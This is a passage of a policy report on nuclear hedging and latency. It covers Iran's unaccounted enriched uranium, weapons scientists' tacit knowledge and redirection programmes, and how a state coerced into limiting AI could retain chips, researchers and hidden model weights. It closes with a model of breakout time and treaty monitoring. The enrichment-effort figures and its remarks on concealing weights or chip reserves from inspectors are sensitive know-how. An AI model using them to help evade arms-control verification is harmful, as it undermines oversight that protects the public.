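The most forceful remedy was the attack of June 2025. In twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran can almost certainly enrich far less uranium than it could before the attacks.

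But Iran may still have the uranium it had already enriched. The IAEA estimated the stock of 60 per cent material at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish how much remains, in what form or where. Some may now lie under rubble, and the bombing may have damaged or scattered some.

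If Iran can recover its 60 per cent enriched uranium, it needs very little enrichment capacity to make it weapons-grade. Enriching it to 90 per cent takes roughly 60 separative work units per significant quantity, compared with about 5,400 when starting from natural uranium, so Iran's large plants had already done about 99 per cent of the work before they were bombed. A small hidden plant could do the rest, but engineers would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon.

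The plant at Isfahan is therefore worrying. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began and have still not seen it. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), so the plant could be operating or empty.

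Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. The only place they have visited is the power plant at Bushehr (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*). In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Both complaints can be true. The threat of attack is a good reason for a government not to reveal where its uranium is, but a government planning a bomb would also give that reason.

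Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. This suggests that US intelligence has gaps, as it did on Taiwan's programme before Chang Hsien-yi supplied the decisive evidence. Inspectors could measure much of Iran's latency before the bombing, but outsiders now have to estimate it.

The strikes could not destroy what the surviving engineers know. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues that Iran's expertise and its wish for a bomb will at least partly survive the fighting. It also predicts that some of the neighbours Iran attacked in 2026 will want nuclear weapons of their own. If so, bombing one state that hedges may lead others to start hedging.

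Iraq's history suggests that inspections after a bombing matter a great deal. Its nuclear programme continued in secret after the Osirak strike of 1981, which no inspections followed, but never recovered after 1991, when inspectors came in after the bombing. So far Iran looks more like Iraq after 1981 than after 1991. The comparison is imperfect, because Iran has lost much more than one reactor and its enemies have shown that they will strike again. There is also no public proof that Iran has decided to build a bomb.

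Force has therefore probably reduced Iran's latency, though nobody outside Iran can measure by how much. It has also given the government a stronger reason to want a nuclear hedge. Iran's threats to expand enrichment are no longer very convincing, so the missing uranium may be its best remaining bargaining chip.

An agreement could still remove that uranium. In June Trump announced a framework agreement to end the war, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). He has also suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association argues that the Saudi deal makes a suspension harder to obtain, because Iran has long objected to limits that other countries do not face. Letting inspectors find and remove the 60 per cent stock would reduce Iran's latency more than bombing another centrifuge hall. But that stock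 is Iran's most valuable insurance, and Iran would want more than fuel in return for giving it up to a government that has bombed it twice.

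## Weapons scientists as retained capability, and programmes to redirect them

When an agreement makes a state close a plant and ship out its uranium, the engineers still know how to do their work. In South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq, most of the weapons scientists stayed in the country after the halt. Although inspectors can weigh plutonium, nobody has a good way to measure how much a physicist remembers about designing a bomb. The importance of the scientists' skill depends on whether newcomers could do the same work from documents alone.

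### Why documents are not enough

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that written records alone could not preserve the ability to build nuclear weapons. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they learn by practice and usually from someone who already has it. Tacit knowledge fades without practice, and it disappears if its last holders die without teaching anyone. After a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, a country would therefore have to reinvent nuclear weapons even if it had kept all the records.

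Their first evidence is from the wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as moulding high explosive into exact shapes without cracks or bubbles.

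MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said it took experience to know when to trust the results. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the size of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to emphasise skills that only testing could maintain. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that these skills mattered.

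The third body of evidence is that countries struggled to copy a bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a diagram and detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master implosion, the technique of squeezing the core with explosives.

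These histories are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet and British programmes also had to make their own plutonium, so we don't know how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, could use existing American bomb material and read Los Alamos's secrets, but its first two test bombs, in 1953, failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis treats these failures as an excellent example of how hard the work is even for well-informed scientists. However, Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, so the failures don't show that it would have failed to copy an old one.

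### How quickly a halted programme could relearn

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate their argument. Engineers today know a bomb is possible, which encourages them to persist. They can learn many of the skills elsewhere, especially in nuclear power, where reactor designers also study how neutrons behave, and in conventional weapons that use shaped explosive charges. And a state that wanted only a crude bomb might need much less skill than the large programmes developed. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa had taken some short cuts of this kind.

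Machines can also replace skill. Dennis compares bomb-making with a common method of copying DNA, which once worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. Iraq bought a lot of relevant equipment before 1991, including furnaces for casting uranium and high-speed cameras, but was still short of skilled people. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably doesn't stop it.

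South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq had never finished a bomb, so they retained only part of the skill needed to build one. Civilian work can maintain some of that skill indefinitely. A country with a large nuclear power industry, like South Korea, will always have people who understand reactor physics.

The rest of the skill fades too slowly to constrain a state much in the first few years after a halt. Taiwan's nuclear institute was preparing for rapid bomb production eight years after the 1977 agreement, well within a scientist's career. Iraq's weapons skills had apparently faded after twelve years. A foreign power that wants faster results has to find the scientists other work or, more brutally, remove them.

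### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The largest attempt to find other work for weapons scientists followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Foreign governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) published a survey of Russia's nuclear cities in which more than 62 per cent of employees earned under $50 a month, and 14 per cent of experts said they would like to work outside Russia.

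In February 1992 James Baker, the American secretary of state, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It opened in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, often with foreign colleagues. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), it had by then allocated $836 million from donors including the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. A parallel centre in Ukraine had the same purpose.

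ISTC's *Fact Sheet* puts its funding to date at more than $1.6 billion, spread over more than 4,500 projects and 80,000 grants to scientists. Some scientists presumably received several grants, so it has probably funded fewer than 80,000 people. Hunter and Salama, in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, wrote in the mid-2000s that American-backed programmes had given more than $600 million to projects employing over 58,000 former Soviet scientists. That is only about $10,000 per scientist, and some of it must have paid for equipment, but someone earning $50 a month would have needed about seventeen years to earn that much.

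President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 to withdraw Russia from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) and gave no reason. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia had come to regard the programme as obsolete as its economy grew. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the centre moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The centre still exists, with a broader security mission, but it no longer works with Russia, whose scientists had caused the most concern.

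### Whether the grants worked

The best evidence is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, which Ball and Gerber (2005) analysed in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They asked whether the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, and 21 per cent said they would consider it, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. The figure was 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest.

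Half of the sample had received grants, so the two groups should average about 18.5 per cent, not 21. Some of the figures may be statistical estimates rather than raw counts. Even so, with about 300 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap this large.

It is less clear that the grants caused the gap. Scientists who win foreign grants may have better prospects at home or more to lose by working for a hostile state. Applicants the donors rejected would have been a fairer comparison group, but there were only about 70, and Ball's summary combines them with people who had never applied. She did report that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to work for such a state than those with only Russian grants, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects their ability to win funding.

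The survey also missed the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Ball worked for the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the US government's science-centre programme funded the research, so neither she nor the sponsor was entirely neutral. It is also much easier to say one would consider a job in Iran than to move there. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where newer nuclear states found staff if they did not recruit unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. If few of these scientists went abroad, the grants may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start.

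Critics objected that the money kept weapons teams together. One critic, quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011), said the centre's support for institutes that still worked on weapons had probably undone any good it did. Its defenders replied that it had created a civilian research community in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 per cent agreed that Western funding had encouraged more non-military work, though half the respondents had received some of that funding.

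This objection was not very serious for Russia, which was a nuclear power and would have kept its weapons institutes anyway. It would be much more serious for a state that had just given up a weapons programme under threat. To stop scientists from leaving, a donor should keep them employed at home, preferably in familiar work with familiar colleagues, but this would also make it easier for their government to restart the programme. To prevent that, the donor should split up the teams and give their members unrelated work. Saddam Hussein's officials moved Iraqi weapons scientists into other jobs in whole groups, and a foreign grant programme could easily keep teams together by accident.

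### Iraq and Libya

The United States started a smaller scheme in Iraq in December 2003. The Washington Times (2003) reported a first phase costing $2 million, followed by up to $20 million for reconstruction projects that would employ weapons specialists. Officials thought hundreds of Iraqis might be eligible, and others put the number in the thousands. The occupation authorities proposed $102–113 million for redirecting scientists and related work, but Hunter and Salama found it hard to trace how much money reached scientists.

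By March 2009 the scheme had engaged just over 140 people, according to the U.S. State Department's *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program* (2009), a leaked cable. They received monthly stipends through a centre in Baghdad. The centre was meant for meeting, study and work, but the scientists mostly went there to collect their money. The department planned to close the centre by March 2010, stop the stipends, and pay for training and research projects instead. It also planned to end separate funding for the scheme by 2014.

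Violence was a large part of the problem, because Iraqis who cooperated with the occupying forces became targets. David Kay, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons until January 2004, said that one scientist was killed immediately after talking to his team and that another survived six bullets. David Albright wanted Washington to help scientists leave Iraq, which was the opposite of the scheme's aim. How much danger these scientists posed is also debatable. Kay thought that a government seeking nuclear expertise would do better to approach A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, whose technology was far more advanced than Iraq's.

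Hundreds of experts worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Libya before the government renounced them in 2003. The United States then spent about $2 million a year on civilian work for former weapons scientists, according to Badr, a science journalist. The projects included desalination, oil and gas production, and nuclear medicine, and much of the effort centred on the Tajoura nuclear research site near Tripoli. The 2011 civil war interrupted the programme. Washington later asked Libya's interim government for permission to contact the scientists again, according to Fox News' *U.S. officials program aims to prevent Libyan scientists and terror groups ties*, so it had evidently lost touch with them when the country was least able to control them.

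Redirecting weapons scientists has rarely been a high priority, even for the governments that pay for it. The Arms Control Association's *Securing WMD Expertise* explains that this work received the smallest share of US funding for reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, partly because it produces no quick, countable results. A scientist's decision not to work abroad is harder to document than a dismantled missile.

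### Killing the scientists

Israel took the opposite approach in Iran, killing almost 20 nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Nine died in the first strikes, on 13 June. The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives, including the teenage son of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber. A later strike killed Sedighi Saber himself.

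Experts disagree about how far this set Iran back. The Institute, which Albright heads, concluded that the weapons programme had lost its "most capable and experienced personnel". *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports an Israeli estimate that the war as a whole had delayed Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons by "many years". But it argues that Iran could replace its lost scientists over time. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, cites early intelligence assessments that the programme might have been set back by only months.

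None of these delay estimates separates the effect of the scientists' deaths from the effect of the damage to the plants. The estimates also measure different things, since a country can rebuild centrifuges without being able to design a warhead. Israel also had an interest in presenting the war as a success.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the news agency UNB that blueprints exist and that the next generation of PhD students "will eventually figure it out". He is probably right about the long run. But if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the students will learn more slowly from blueprints than they would have from the dead scientists. Because Iran's dedicated weapons programme ended in 2003, the people with the most practical experience were probably ageing and hard to replace. How much Iran lost depends on what they had already taught younger colleagues, which outsiders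 don't know.

Killing scientists also deprives foreign governments of information, because it gives the scientists' own government a reason to hide the survivors. Iran has had strong reason to do so since the attacks of 2025. Redirection programmes make scientists easier to track. The American official John Bolton said the scheme for Iraqi scientists would let Washington "keep tabs on their whereabouts". Scientists on foreign grants meet foreigners regularly, and a sponsor might notice if a whole team stopped turning up. But redirection works only if the scientists' own government allows it. A government that wants to hedge can refuse the grants, or accept them and use the sponsor's money to keep its weapons team together.

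## What a state forced to limit AI could keep in reserve

No government has yet forced another to limit its AI work, so there is no AI equivalent of South Korea or Taiwan to study. In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely, and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments agree on inspections that apply mainly to the United States, because it has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. The coerced state here has more capability than any other, which was never true in the nuclear cases.

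What a state could keep in reserve would depend on what it had promised. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A state under that cap could still own chips, run data centres, employ researchers and use its existing models. All of these would help it resume forbidden work, but some are much easier to detect than others, and some stay useful for longer.

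| Component | Visibility | How fast it loses value | Whether civilian use sustains it | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | High in large clusters, low in storage | Within a few years, if rivals keep buying better ones | Yes | Centrifuges |
| Chip factories | High | Slowly | Yes | A centrifuge factory |
| Power and buildings | High | Slowly | Yes | An enrichment hall and its power supply |
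| Researchers | Moderate: their names are easier to learn than their work | Over years without practice | Yes | Weapons scientists |
| Algorithms | Very low | Quickly, when someone finds better ones | Yes | Bomb designs and simulation codes |
| Stored model weights | Very low | Quickly, if others keep training better models | Yes, for models the agreement permits | Highly enriched uranium |

### Chips, factories and electricity

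*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a single AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Large data centres are hard to hide. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A cluster a tenth of that size would draw only 13 to 18 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and chips stored in a warehouse draw none. Customs officers also cannot detect chips by their radiation, as they can uranium.

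A government might hide chips in storage, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones make them obsolete within a few years or even months. Plutonium, by contrast, keeps for centuries. Belfield's argument is good while other countries are racing ahead, but weaker under an agreement that stops everyone, because a hidden stock of old chips then only has to train a model slightly better than existing ones. Chip factories would also probably keep improving their products for civilian customers, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute therefore keeps growing during a pause.

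Those factories are part of the reserve. Demand for phone chips would keep advanced plants running throughout a ban, and the same plants can switch to making AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. However, each finished chip needs more than one die, as well as memory that China finds much harder to make.

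Buildings and grid connections may be the most useful things to keep, because they age slowly and can take a long time to replace. Finke notes that the fastest build of a large AI data centre took about four months, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that power and cooling systems can take years. A government that scrapped its AI chips and filled the halls with ordinary computing would keep this infrastructure without breaking any rule.

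### Researchers, algorithms and stored models

Iraq's weapons scientists lost much of their skill in twelve years of unrelated work. AI researchers under a training cap would keep their skills, because they could lawfully train smaller models and make existing ones run better. They would be more like reactor physicists in a country with a large nuclear power industry, though their permitted work would be even closer to the forbidden work. However, a long ban might lead many of them to leave the country. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad.

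AI could also make those people less important. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and a stored model that can choose and run experiments contains some of the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought only people could pass on. A government could then disband a team and keep part of its ability on a disk. The government would still need chips to run the model and some people who knew what to ask it to do, but perhaps far fewer people than a weapons laboratory needs.

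Algorithms, the methods for training and running models, are harder still to limit. A cap on compute does not stop researchers from finding better methods, as Finke acknowledges. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 180 in five years. An equivalent change would cut the significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kg to 44 grams. A ban would probably slow this progress, since researchers test many ideas on large clusters, but progress at even half that rate would make a fixed cap much less restrictive.

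A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weights resemble enriched uranium in that most of the expensive work is already done, but unlike uranium, a government can copy them as often as it likes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. A hidden drive could therefore hold a finished model, while the barrel in Mahdi Obeidi's garden would have saved Iraq only some design work.

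Published weights are practically impossible to recall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run many smaller ones on their own computers. An inspector would gain little by finding a copy of a public model. The worrying case is an unpublished model more capable than the agreement allows, which a state could keep by not deleting it.

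### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz replies that knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. That seems right. An important example here is the usual tests for hedging, which would fail for AI because they depend on a civilian purpose being implausible.

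Iran's enrichment industry looked suspicious because the country's reactors did not need it. There is no comparable way to tell when a state has more AI chips than its civilian uses require. Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest technology companies at roughly $725 billion for 2026, and that spending can be explained without a military motive. A state could therefore have enormous latent AI capability without any official deciding to hedge. The companies that own most of the infrastructure would also lobby to keep it, as the ministries and builders behind Japan's plutonium programme did.

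AI work also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. IAEA inspectors found suspicious particles at a South Korean site about fifteen years after the plutonium experiment there. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions for just as long, and its owner can erase the records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that AI inspectors may have to judge compliance from limited access to code, hardware or models, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

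AI should be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because fewer companies supply the hardware. Belfield writes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five governments cooperated, they could stop a state from replacing its chips, much as the United States stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant.

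The United States and its partners could use this control against China or Saudi Arabia, but China could not use it to coerce the United States. Some chips also get past it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a twentieth of a 100,000-chip cluster. Smuggling on that scale could supply a small hidden reserve, but not a national industry.

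### What China did when the chips stopped coming

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These restrictions deny China supplies, but China has not promised to limit its AI. It is racing openly, not hedging under an agreement. The closest nuclear parallel is Brazil, which responded to a denial of supply by building its own centrifuges.

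China has responded in much the same way. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips now have more than half of China's AI chip market, though Nvidia, the American market leader, still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

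The total is still small by American standards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much weaker, its output amounts to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the main bottleneck. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks from abroad, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Much of the Samsung memory in it was too old for Huawei's newest design, so it probably went into an earlier chip. The episode supports Belfield's view that AI hardware is poorly suited to stockpiling. But it also shows that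 companies will buy ahead when they expect a ban, and negotiations over an AI agreement would give everyone plenty of time to do so.

China has also turned down chips it could have bought. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Beijing later discouraged purchases of the better H200 as well, to shift demand to Chinese products. They take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI. Beijing may also be insuring itself against another cut-off, since a government that expects one has good reason to accept worse chips now in return for a stronger industry later.

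Chinese developers can also get round the shortage by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American lawmakers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, though it is hard to measure how much this has helped them. Keeping distillation in reserve would be of little use during a general halt, because nobody would be releasing stronger models to copy.

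It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. China made domestic chipmaking a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls began, and according to a Brookings article, its focus on efficient models is partly a matter of government priorities and partly a response to scarce chips and capital. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired, citing the fact that Chinese open models now account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, but those models are popular partly because they are cheap. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, and nobody knows what it would be if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted.

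The chip controls have probably made China more determined to make its own chips, but have also kept its supply far smaller than it would otherwise be. In the nuclear cases, too, outside pressure limited plants more reliably than it changed what governments wanted. That limit may be weakening for China, though. Epoch AI says that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and had to return to Nvidia's. But AEI, a Washington institute, says that a Chinese developer reportedly used domestic chips to train a model, released in June 2026, that may rival the best American systems at hacking.

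### Sovereign AI and the American directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Like the chip controls, the order denied supply, and this time it affected allies.

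Many of them reacted as though Washington had threatened them. Euronews (2026) collected calls from European politicians for investment in home-grown AI. In *Dependence Day* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, warned against playing down the event. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude more generally that "coercion invites exit". They compare the case to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou because Washington might deny them its GPS signal.

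The dates weaken this evidence. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the directive (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. A Chinese company released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to it. The marketing may have been, but training such a model takes longer than a day.

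Governments also tried to get their access back. Five days after the directive, President Emmanuel Macron was asking American companies and other G7 leaders about supplying the models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the directive was a clumsy safety measure not aimed at Europe. That is probably true, but a government that has just lost a service will worry about losing it again, whatever the motive.

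These national programmes, usually called "sovereign AI", are mostly insurance against losing a supplier. They are not hedging in this report's sense, because none of these countries has agreed to limit AI. Few of the programmes offer much independence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The EU plans four or five large AI centres, which would together hold about 400,000 to 500,000 imported chips. A single American site, Colossus 2, already has more.

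Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of AI models they have lawfully obtained, along with enough machines to run them. This form of insurance is cheaper, at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and more relevant to hedging. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says China was considering in July whether to restrict exports of its future models. Even if it did, it could not take back copies that others already had. A state that built this reserve because it feared losing access to new models would still have it if it later signed an AI agreement under threat.

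### Whether coercion would add to the reserve

Coercion may well lead to more hedging in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. A government that stops under threat may believe that whoever resumes first will gain a decisive advantage, and it has just learned that its rival is willing to use force or economic pressure. Hedging would also be easier. South Korea's plutonium option depended on a French plant that Washington was able to block, but a coerced AI power could keep its data centres running commercially, its researchers on permitted projects and a forbidden model on a few hidden drives. If the agreement had an end date, the state's companies could openly prepare for that day, which Finke identifies as a weakness of fixed time limits.

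The opposing argument is that a state would keep nearly all of this whether or not anyone had coerced it. Suppose two countries accept the same cap, one under threat and the other because it fears the technology. Both would keep their researchers, both need data centres for their hospitals, banks and armies, and both have companies that want to keep selling AI services. Their chips and power stations might later look identical. The European and Chinese plans support this view, since both governments wanted more capacity before the events that supposedly provoked the plans.

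The second argument is more convincing about the size of the reserve, because a state would hold so much of it for commercial reasons. Coercion could even shrink the reserve if the stronger side insisted on removing chips or stopping new supplies, though a state that had built its economy on AI would resist such demands much harder than Taiwan resisted losing a research reactor. The first argument is more convincing about secrecy. A government that had limited AI out of its own fear would have less reason to hide an unpublished model from inspectors, or to refuse them entry, than one that was waiting for the threat to pass.

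Total compute would be a poor measure of AI hedging. Spending that earns nothing would be better evidence. A company that owns a $30,000 chip wants to use it before it becomes obsolete, so a warehouse full of idle chips would be more suspicious than a busy data centre. A large team trained to build forbidden models but with no product to work on would also be suspicious, as would an expensive grid connection to an empty hall. But a hidden copy of a model costs almost nothing to keep, so inspectors would probably need an informant to find it.

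## How quickly a state could break out of an AI agreement, and what could slow it

In the nuclear cases, breakout time depended mostly on how quickly a state could get bomb material. By October 2023 Iran could have made enough material for a first bomb within weeks, while South Korea would need more than two years. Outsiders can estimate these times because inspectors count centrifuges and weigh uranium. Nobody has a tested way to estimate breakout time for a state that has promised to limit AI. In a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the warning time shrinks even while everyone obeys the agreement.

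### A pause in which the warning time shrinks

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a hypothetical agreement between two countries to stop improving their most capable AI for 36 months. When they stop, one country, the follower, is six months behind the other, the leader. Both continue safety research, serve their customers and buy more chips. Then the follower secretly resumes development. The leader has to find out and respond before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

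The follower can do its own research or learn from the leader, so its progress has two parts:

follower's progress per month = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · *p* + δ · *G*

The first part is the country's own research. *a* is its research speed at the start, *p* is how much its current AI speeds up that research, and e^(γ*t*) is the growth in its research capacity after *t* months. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. The second part is what the country learns from the leader. *G* is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that closes this way each month, about 10.6 per cent.

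When the pause starts, learning from the leader accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn each month, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. It can close the gap faster if it waits, because after two years of obeying the agreement it has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity, although its AI is no better than on the first day.

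| Month in which the follower resumes | Months it needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters it, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

Detection this slow could still deter cheating, even though the average discovery would come long after the follower had caught up, because deterrence only requires cheating to be worth less on average than complying. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and an open race follows. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth the same as complying.

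As the catch-up time falls, the two countries need more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. If the catch-up time is *w* months, this takes 0.383/*w* units of monitoring, and each unit costs 27. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Cooperation can therefore last only until the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

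Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. After that, the model no longer applies, because the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the leader needs two months to respond after a discovery, cooperation fails in month 10.9.

These results are about deterring a breakout rather than preventing one. A follower that ignored the odds would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 per cent on the first day would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would pay.

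### What the model assumes

Almost all of these numbers are assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a group of AI forecasters, and chose illustrative figures for the growth of compute, the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring. The model fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. It also treats catching up as decisive, although in the same example the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

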